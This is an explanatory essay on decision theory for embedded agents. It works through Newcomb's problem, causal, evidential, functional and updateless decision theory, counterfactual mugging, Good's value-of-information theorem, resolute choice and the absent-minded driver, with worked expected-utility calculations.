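# Decision theory for embedded agents: whether updating, self-prediction and commitment have general solutions

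## Agents that are part of the world they model

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. On the standard account, the agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and values to possible outcomes, then takes the action with the best average result. This works well when the agent is separate from what it is deciding about, as a chess player is from the board. Problems arise when the agent must predict its own behaviour as well as the rest of the world's, and when other things in the world can predict, copy or alter it. Researchers call such an agent embedded. They disagree about whether a single theory can tell every embedded agent how to learn, what to believe about its own choices and when to bind itself in advance, or whether good choices always depend on particular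 facts about the agent's surroundings.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

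Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function that takes her actions as input, only a world in which her choice of action is one more fact. Since she will take just one action, it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have turned out worse. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it.

Agents like Alexei are dualistic: they stand outside their environment and touch it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The best-known formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which spreads its probability over all computable environments and is itself uncomputable. Emmy is embedded, and Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like her:

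- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

The features are connected. A world much larger than the agent can contain a second copy of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel ends. If two robots run the same program on the same memories, for example, it is not obvious whether each should act as though its decision determines what both do.

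Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent faces several problems different in kind from Alexei's, so a rougher version of Alexei's solution would not help. One could reply that every real agent is embedded, including chess players, and that dualistic models have still served well enough as idealizations. But Demski and Garrabrant do not object to idealization, or to the fact that nobody could ever run AIXI.

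### The standard machinery

Expected utility is the core of the standard account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces it with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail it is wasted too, so he had better not study. He has overlooked that studying makes passing likelier. The remedy is to weigh each outcome by its probability if he performs the act in question:

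EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

Here A is an act, S₁ and S₂ are states the world might be in, and U measures how much the agent values the result. Suppose passing adds 10 to the student's utility, and studying subtracts 1 but raises his chance of passing from 40 to 90 per cent. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

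The usual rule for updating probabilities on new evidence is conditionalization. The agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before the evidence arrives. When it learns E, it sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to one. In symbols, the new probability of H is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). Suppose someone who has lost her keys gives 50 per cent to her coat, 30 to the kitchen and 20 to the car. If she finds that they are not in her coat, the kitchen rises to 60 per cent and the car to 40, and the ratio between them stays at three to two.

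Conditionalization needs a prior to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that after seeing a hundred black ravens, an agent that conditionalizes may become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending entirely on its prior, and that philosophers dispute whether rationality requires anything of a prior beyond coherence. Emmy has a further difficulty because she can't store a complete description of a world that contains her. Conditionalization works by eliminating hypotheses, so it can settle on the truth only if the truth was among them at the start. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent whose hypotheses omit the truth can still predict almost as well as the best of them, but its probabilities may oscillate forever.

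The last piece is the policy, a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two actions and three possible observations, there are eight policies. Alexei can choose a whole policy before the game starts, or he can wait and choose each action after conditionalizing on what he observes. Both procedures lead him to the same actions, but they can lead Emmy to different ones, and much of the argument over updating is about which procedure she should then follow.

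### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret the word "if" in the formula for expected utility. In 1969 Robert Nozick published the example that exposed this disagreement, which he named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box A holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box B holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only B or take both. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

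| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "the probability of S if A" as the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A). The agent asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had performed the act. With a 99 per cent predictor, and counting dollars as utility, the sums are:

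EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So an agent that follows EDT takes one box, and it would do so with any predictor more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The boxes are already full or empty and nothing the agent does now will change that, so B has the same probability p of being full either way:

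EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out 1,000 dollars ahead whatever p is.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who gets a million dollars would have done better by taking both boxes. Some concede that a person who expected to face the problem would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but insist that the act is still a mistake. This position is awkward for an agent that can rewrite its own code, because the agent can install the disposition directly.

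Critics of EDT cite the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and the love of smoking. An EDT agent who enjoys smoking gives it up anyway because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though her choice cannot affect whether she has it. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that she can notice her own desire to smoke, and that once she has, the act adds no further evidence. But the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, advise dropping the lesion example altogether. If the agent lives among people who also follow EDT, none of them smokes, so the correlation between smoking and the lesion does not exist.

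Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses whichever output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account that anything else that runs or accurately models the same procedure will vary with that output. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor models its reasoning, and it smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought the theory into philosophy journals, where it remains contentious. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when both boxes are transparent the rational agent takes both, even though nearly everyone who does so leaves with 1,000 dollars. FDT also requires a map of which facts depend on the output of which computation. Yudkowsky and Soares have no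 method for constructing one, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

### Learning, self-prediction and commitment

Newcomb's problem already contains the three questions that embedded agents raise, though each has a more homely form.

An agent's best choice can depend on whether it uses the probabilities it held before or after learning something. Suppose two neighbouring farmers agree that if hail ruins one harvest, the other farmer will share his. Hail then ruins one harvest. Leaving aside his reputation and future hail, the lucky farmer gains nothing by sharing, according to his updated probabilities. But by the probabilities he held in spring, being someone who would share was well worth it, provided his neighbour could tell. Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates responses using those prior probabilities, so under UDT he shares.

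An agent can rely on its later choices without predicting them. A driver setting out for a strange city, for example, plans her route but leaves each turn of the wheel to her later self. Predicting a choice while still making it is harder. An agent certain that it will take a ten-dollar bill over a five gives probability zero to taking the five, so P(S | A) for that act is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent who is still deliberating has no probabilities for its own acts. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, disagreed and argued that an agent who regards itself as free may assign these probabilities without basing them on its past record.

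An agent can benefit from committing in advance to an action it will later want to avoid. A job applicant, for example, may resolve never to disclose her last salary, even to an employer it would impress, because otherwise other employers could draw conclusions from her silence. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a High or a Low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she shows her Low cards, he knows that a hidden card is High. She then loses nothing on a Low card and a dollar on a High card, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only answer one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the deal, she would therefore like to commit to hiding her card, but if she draws a Low card, she will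 want to show it.

### What "a general solution" could mean

People who disagree about whether these questions have general answers often mean different things by "general". The most ambitious meaning is a rule that gets the best results in every environment, but no rule does this if the environments are unrestricted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which has the agent take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does very well wherever a reliable predictor rewards agents that follow it and punishes all others. (Which decision problems make a fair test is itself disputed.) Weakening the standard can make it trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy, however foolish,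 is Pareto optimal over a class of environments as broad as the one AIXI considers. Wherever another policy chooses a different action, some environment in the class rewards the original action and punishes the different one. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, had already identified the difficulty as finding a standard that is "sufficiently strong but still satisfiable".

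On a more modest reading, the agent only has to get the best expected results under its own prior. This is easy to achieve, perhaps too easy. AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if its environment is drawn from its prior, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is nearly the definition of AIXI. Two agents that follow the same rule from different priors can do opposite things, and one of them can be ruined.

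Others look for stability, meaning that an agent that can rewrite itself should not want to replace its decision rule. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if using it is permissible by its own standards. CDT may not meet this standard, since a CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow would choose to turn itself into a one-boxer today. But stability alone is weak evidence for a decision rule, because an agent whose only rule is never to change its rules is also stable.

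In the remaining sense, a general solution would be a rule for what to update on that doesn't depend on prior beliefs. In the discussion of his post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto denies that such a rule exists. Yudkowsky had objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self must still decide which later actions may depend on which later facts, and that agents with different priors will decide this differently. He also granted that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximize expected value by its own prior. A theory can therefore be general in one of these senses and not in another.

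If no decision rule is best everywhere, a rule that does well succeeds partly because of environmental regularities, which are contingent facts about the agent's surroundings. One is that irreversible mistakes are rare, which matters because an agent that learns by trial and error needs to survive its errors. Another may be that predictors are rare. Cole Wyeth, in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), writes that the real world contains essentially no Newcomb-like problems, and concludes that EDT is in practice an excellent approximation to the more elaborate updateless theory. Even if that is right about human life so far, it may not stay true for artificial agents. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), observe that many AI agents can be instances of one base model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever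 the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When two copies of a model play this game, each faces what amounts to Newcomb's problem, with the other copy as the predictor.

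## Counterfactual mugging and whether to act on new evidence

The two farmers who agreed to share after hail had made a promise and would remain neighbours. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the agent has promised nothing and will never meet the other party again. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates the case with smaller sums. Omega, who predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have done on heads, and gives the agent 100 dollars if it would have paid and nothing otherwise. The agent learns about the game only after the coin has landed heads, when Omega asks for the 10 dollars.

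Judged by the probabilities from before the toss, paying is the better response:

EU(pay on heads) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45

EU(refuse on heads) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0. Only the probability of tails has changed, from a half to zero. Agents that follow CDT or EDT condition on heads before they choose, so they refuse. Yet if they had learned about the game before the coin was flipped, they would have wanted to commit to paying. They are dynamically inconsistent because they depart from the plan they would have made earlier, even though that plan allowed for heads.

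Nesov rules out the usual ways around the problem. In his version, Omega asks for 100 dollars and offers 10,000. An agent with advance warning could sign a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if it failed to pay, but Nesov's agent gets no warning. The deal is unique, so the agent has no reputation to protect. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics, if there are any, so the agent can't reason that a copy elsewhere is collecting the prize. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor, however. With the smaller sums, paying has the higher expected value before the toss as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 55 per cent of the time.

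### The value of free information

The mugging is awkward for the standard account because of a well-known proof that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that an agent that can make a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well by making it, and better if the result might change its choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

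Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates this with a racehorse. A bet on the horse wins or loses one dollar, and the agent can listen to a tip before deciding whether to bet. Suppose the tipster is as likely to forecast a win as a loss, and that the horse has an 80 per cent chance of winning after a favourable forecast and a 30 per cent chance after an unfavourable one. Its overall chance is 55 per cent, so betting without the tip is worth 10 cents. An agent that listens bets only after a favourable forecast. That bet is worth 60 cents and the agent makes it half the time, so listening is worth 30 cents.

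The general proof compares two sums. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of the observation, and let A range over the available acts:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × max_A EU(A | Eₖ) ≥ max_A Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ)

On the left, the agent looks first and takes the best act for each result. On the right, it takes the one act that is best on average across all results. The left side cannot be smaller, since an agent that has looked can still take the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. If it picks the best tax regime for each state separately, it does at least as well as with a single regime for the whole country.

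But the comparison works only if Alabama's taxes have no effect on incomes in Wyoming. The proof has a matching premise, made explicit by Ahmed and Salow, that the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the acts depends. Counterfactual mugging violates this premise because Omega's treatment of the agent depends on how the agent would respond to the information. Suppose the agent hears of the game in advance and can decide either before or after seeing the coin. If it decides before, it chooses to pay on heads, and this policy has an expected value of 45 dollars. If it looks first, it will refuse to pay on heads, and because Omega will have foreseen this, it will get nothing on tails either. Looking therefore reduces the agent's expected winnings by 45 dollars, even though looking is free. The left-hand sum in Good's proof omits this loss because it uses the best act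 for heads as though that choice had no effect on the value of tails.

Good's theorem can also fail when a predictor responds to whether the agent looks at the evidence at all. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz (2021) describes an agent who must choose between a black box and a white box, and who can first check whether it is raining, which is irrelevant to the choice. A reliable predictor has put one dollar in the black box if she expected the agent to check, and two dollars in the white box if she did not. The agent thinks each equally likely. A CDT agent that doesn't check takes the white box, with an expected payoff of one dollar. If it checks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which had an expected payoff of only 50 cents before the check.

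New evidence can leave an agent worse off even when no predictor is involved. A reader who learns the ending of a crime novel can no longer enjoy the suspense. Ahmed and Salow add the example of a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring candidates, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three candidates are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. This assumes that the agent cannot tell exactly what its own evidence is, which is disputed. In place of "look before you leap", they recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever this is free. The agent chooses among all the ways its act could depend on the answer, including not at all, and need never learn the answer itself. For example, it could program a computer to place the bet. This amounts to choosing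 a policy, as updateless decision theory also does.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the agent as a program that has its own source code and a record of everything it remembers and observes. The program considers what would happen, in every world it cares about, if it returned one output rather than another on that record. It never sets the probability of any world to zero. This is now called UDT 1.0, and Demski and colleagues write it as

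π\*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here o is the observation, a is an action available after it, and u is the agent's utility. π\* is the agent's own policy, so "π\*(o) = a" means "I do a when I observe o", and argmax selects the action that makes the expression largest. Eₚ is the expected value under the prior p. An updateful agent differs only in using p conditional on o. In the mugging, o is the observation that the coin landed heads and Omega wants 10 dollars. The prior expected value is 45 if the agent pays and 0 if it refuses, so the updateless agent pays.

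UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so it can fail when two responses need to be coordinated. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and has it choose again. The agent knows throughout that pressing green both times earns 10 dollars, pressing red both times earns 5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. Suppose it thinks it presses green in the other round with probability q. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below one third. An agent that starts out expecting itself to press red may therefore press red twice and earn 5 dollars. This problem arises only because the agent knows which round it is in. If it couldn't tell the rounds apart, it would make one choice for both and press green.

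Dai's repair, published in 2010 and called UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax_π Eₚ(u | π\* = π)

In the button game this means comparing four policies, worth 10, 5, 0 and 0 dollars, and the agent presses green both times. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) explains that the agent finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it considers its actual input, and then only looks up the answer. No agent in a complicated world could do this, which is why Demski and colleagues regard UDT 1.0 as the more realistic starting point. Both versions rely on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a function that assigns probabilities to the consequences of each output. Dai leaves this function unspecified, which matters most when Omega uses a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi, as its coin.

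An agent that never updates can still act as if it had learned from evidence. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score under the prior is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would state the same numbers after conditioning on the draws. They match because what the agent says after two red balls, for example, affects its score only in the worlds where the first two balls are red, so the other worlds have no bearing on what it should say.

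### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Well before Nesov's post, philosophers were arguing about plans that look good at first and bad later. They distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute choice, and the differences show up if the agent hears of Omega's game in advance and can spend one dollar on a contract that forces it to pay on heads. A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best, which is to pay without buying the contract, and never considers whether it will stick to it. It changes its mind if the coin lands heads, and because Omega foresees this, the plan is worth nothing. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would refuse to pay without the contract, so it buys the contract and expects to gain 44 dollars. A resolute agent adopts the plan and carries it out without the contract, for an expected 45 dollars.

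Without the contract, the sophisticated agent cannot make itself pay, and it too ends up with nothing. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. The standing objection is that the resolute agent acts against its preferences at the moment of action, and it is not obvious that a rational agent can do that. Andreou surveys two replies in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Some philosophers hold that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. Others evaluate ways of deliberating rather than single acts, and hold that it is rational to follow a beneficial one even when it leads to an act one would otherwise reject.

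Defenders of standard decision theory can also deny that the theory needs fixing. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size, so the whole apple is worth 1, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off. So she takes them all and ends up at −9, as she knew from the start she would. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory. The same defence applies to an agent that refuses to pay Omega.

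Meacham replies that "binding" can mean two things. An agent might have extra options that fix its later acts, like the contract above, or it might have the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. Only extra options help an agent that follows standard decision theory, because even with willpower it cannot carry out a plan that violates the theory while still following the theory. Meacham rejects the excuse about binding altogether. He develops an alternative, cohesive decision theory, in which the agent estimates the probabilities it started with and does its part in the plan that is best according to those probabilities. This is close to Dai's original proposal, and it covers a case that ordinary resoluteness does not. Nesov's agent never made a plan to be resolute about, so it can pay only by following a plan it would have made.

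The LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that the reason to pay in counterfactual mugging is separate from the theory of choice. The reason might be cooperation with one's past self, for example, and CDT or EDT can be left alone as an account of choosing. This makes paying easier to accept, because one can admit that the agent loses 10 dollars by it, just as one can admit that keeping a promise may leave a person worse off. But the agent's past self made no commitment, so the agent must still work out which commitments that self would have made, and from what state of knowledge. An updateless agent has to settle the same questions when it fixes its prior.

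### A biased coin

How far back the agent should go in setting aside its knowledge depends on how Omega works. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely at the start. Omega first tosses the coin several times so that the agent can estimate the bias, then makes the official toss that decides the game. They consider two ways Omega might work when the official toss lands tails.

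In Version A, Omega takes the demonstration as given and asks only what this agent, having seen these tosses, would have done on heads. Let h be the agent's probability of heads after the demonstration. Paying is worth

100 × (1 − h) − 10 × h = 100 − 110h

which is positive when h is below 10/11. So the agent should learn from the demonstration, pay if h is below that figure, and refuse if it is above. With a uniform prior, an unbroken run of nine heads puts h at exactly 10/11, and a tenth is enough to make refusing better. The agent still does not condition on the official toss. If the demonstration looked fair, it pays even though it knows that the coin has landed heads.

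In Version B, Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen, adds up the probability that it would pay, and gives it 100 dollars with that probability. Now a decision to pay after ten straight heads improves the agent's prospects on tails whatever the demonstration showed. Suppose Omega weighs each possible demonstration e by its prior probability P(e). A policy of paying after e then adds

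P(e) × (0.5 × 100 − 10 × P(heads | e))

to the agent's prior expected utility. The 0.5 is the prior probability of tails, averaged over all biases. The bracket is never less than 40, however lopsided the demonstration, so the agent should always pay. It may be all but certain after a thousand heads that the coin cannot land tails, and this makes no difference.

The rule is UDT 1.1 in both versions. Demski and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the agent's prior expected utility into branches, one for each observation o it might make:

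E(u | φ) = Σₒ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

Here φ is the supposition that the agent gives a certain response to one particular observation. If φ changes only the value of that observation's branch, the agent maximizes the whole sum by maximizing that one term, which is what an updateful agent does. Dai's urn and the demonstration in Version A are both like this. But if φ changes the value of other branches, or their probabilities, the agent has to take them into account. In the original mugging, paying on heads lowers the value of the heads branch from 0 to −10 and raises that of the tails branch from 0 to 100.

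So no fixed amount of updating suits every case. The agent should condition on everything the predictor holds fixed when working out what the agent would have done, and on nothing else. This is a general rule of a sort, but to apply it the agent needs to know how the predictor works, or at least have a reasonable prior about it. After 20 heads in a row, for instance, paying loses an expected 5 dollars in Version A and gains about 40 in Version B, so an agent that is unsure which version it is in should pay if it gives Version B more than an 11 per cent chance. Although a poor prior continues to determine the agent's choices in Version B, Demski and colleagues find Version A somewhat encouraging, since it shows that an updateless agent with a poor prior can still benefit from better information later.

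### The case against paying

The simplest objection to paying is that the coin has already landed. The agent can no longer end up in the tails world, and money that nobody will receive is no reason to give up 10 dollars. A commenter on Nesov's post replies by supposing that the coin had landed tails and Omega had explained that there was no prize because the agent would have refused to pay. The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays. An agent that wants to be that sort has to pay when asked.

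Another commenter offers an everyday parallel. A company is selling 100-dollar tickets for a 10,000-dollar prize, and only two are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back, although the ticket is now worthless. Other commenters point out that you will see Bob again and want him to keep doing you such favours, whereas Nesov's version rules out future dealings of this kind. The example may show only that people have good habits about repaying friends.

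Schwarz thinks the disposition to pay may be worth having but the act of paying is still a mistake, which is how some causal decision theorists regard one-boxing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he rejects the assumption that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it serves the agent well. What serves an agent well also varies with the predictor. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor gives the million to agents with a disposition to take both boxes. If the reward depends on what the agent does in that game, an updateless agent can simply take both boxes. If it depends on what the agent would do in some other game, the agent has to weigh one game against the other. Neither answer addresses Schwarz's main point. He assesses an act by what it can achieve in the agent's situation, while defenders of paying assess it as part of a policy. They disagree about this even though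 they agree on the 45-dollar figure.

A version of counterfactual mugging in which paying is certain to be better gives weaker support for updatelessness than it seems to. Suppose that Omega asks for 10 dollars however the coin lands, and gives 100 if the agent would have paid on the other side. Agents that pay are certain to gain 90 dollars, and agents that refuse gain nothing. But an EDT agent that expects to act alike on heads and tails can condition on heads and still pay, because its paying now is strong evidence that it would have paid on tails. The agent has to choose between its prior and what it has learned only in the original version, where Omega asks for money on one side of the coin and gives the reward on the other.

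Nesov's commenters also proposed a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people and explains that it would have revealed how to build safe artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who finds this monstrous could reply that the agent has more likely gone mad than met Omega. That is a good reason to doubt Omega's story, but not to refuse if the story is true. At least one commenter said he would commit the murders.

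The objection most relevant to a general theory is that the agent could meet a different predictor. A commenter introduced "No-mega", who gives the prize to agents that would have refused Omega. If the agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, and the prize is 100 dollars in both cases, a policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100p. The agent should therefore pay only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. Nesov replied that the agent commits to paying only in the situation he described, where Omega's existence is given. Such an agent uses its knowledge that it has met Omega but ignores how the coin landed. A thoroughly updateless agent would ignore both facts, so its answer to Omega would depend on how common it had thought each kind of predictor was. Cole Wyeth, who thinks that such predictors hardly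 exist, objects to building updateless agents at all. Even an agent that is right to pay once may also face someone who comes back with further demands over the same toss.

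## The absent-minded driver and beliefs about where one is

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor creates a conflict between an agent's earlier plan and its later judgement. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, get a similar conflict from forgetting alone. A driver sits in a bar, planning his way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this in advance.

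Since he can't tell the junctions apart, he can't plan to do one thing at the first and another at the second. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction, drawing afresh each time. His expected utility is

EU(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

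Now he reaches a junction. He was certain to reach one, and his preferences are the same as before, so it seems that he has no reason to change his plan. But he can now ask which junction he is at. A driver with this plan always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times out of three, so three in every five of his arrivals are at the first. He therefore gives probability 3/5 to being there. If he reconsiders p, and takes his new choice to apply both here and at any junction still to come, its value is

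3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The first bracket is the value of the whole trip, and the second is the value of p if only the second junction is left. The sum is highest at p = 1/3, where it is worth 9/5, against 8/5 for keeping to 2/3. So he drops the plan he made in the bar. Yet a driver who used p = 1/3 from the start would average only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only plan he would not want to change when he reasons this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he expected from his original plan.

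### Deciding at one junction only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. A driver at one junction decides what he does there, and has no control over what he does at the other, where he isn't. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed at p = 2/3 and compare his two options at this one:

EU(leave) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

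EU(continue) = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other value of p passes this test. If he expects to continue at the other junction with a probability below 2/3, he prefers to continue at this one, and if he expects a higher probability, he prefers to leave.

Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same calculation in their original paper and proved that the best advance plan always passes a test of this kind. They disagree with Aumann, Hart and Perry about whether it is the only correct test. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his mind at one junction should assume that he will not change it at the next, where his circumstances will be identical. This is the dispute between CDT and EDT again, since an EDT driver would treat his present act as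 evidence of what he does at the other junction. The calculation that led to p = 1/3 is not consistent with either theory. It assumes that the new choice also applies at a later junction, but it keeps the 3/5 from the old plan, as though the new choice were no evidence of what he did at an earlier one.

The solution also requires the driver to be able to randomize, and Piccione and Rubinstein think this shouldn't be taken for granted. If he can't randomize, he must plan either always to continue or always to leave. If he plans always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either junction, and leaving is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. If he plans always to leave, he must be at the first junction, and he would do better to continue once and leave at the next. A CDT driver who can't randomize therefore has no plan he would keep to.

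### Two rules for beliefs about location

The figure of 3/5 comes from counting arrivals, and not everyone agrees that an agent should form beliefs about its location this way. Philosophers usually argue about this using Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? Thirders say one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Halfers say one half, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake whatever happened.

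Both answers extend to other cases. Under thirding, an agent weights each possible course of events by the number of times it would find itself in its present situation. Under halving, it rules out the courses of events in which it would never be in that situation and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Every trip reaches at least one junction, so a halfer driver at a junction gives the three possible trips the same probabilities as he did in the bar. To get a probability of being at the first junction, he can divide each trip's probability equally among the junctions it reaches. With p = 2/3, the probability of being at the first junction is then 2/3, compared with 3/5 under thirding.

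An EDT driver who is a halfer keeps to the plan. He assumes that his choice of p applies at both junctions and gives each trip its original probability, so he maximizes 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar. A CDT driver who is a halfer continues more often than he planned, because at p = 2/3 he values leaving at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3. An EDT thirder continues less often than he planned. The table shows the probability of continuing that each kind of driver settles on and the expected value of that probability, as calculated in the bar.

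| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

So it makes little sense to ask which updating rule leads to better choices without saying which decision rule it is paired with. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, reached the same conclusion about Sleeping Beauty using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one, knowing the terms, and that together guarantee a loss. One of them, due to Christopher Hitchcock, starts on Sunday, when a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that costs her 15 dollars on heads and pays her 15 on tails. At every waking he offers another, which pays 10 on heads and costs 10 on tails. He adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive. She loses 15 and wins 10 if the coin lands heads, and wins 15 and loses 10 twice if it lands tails, so she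 loses about 5 dollars either way.

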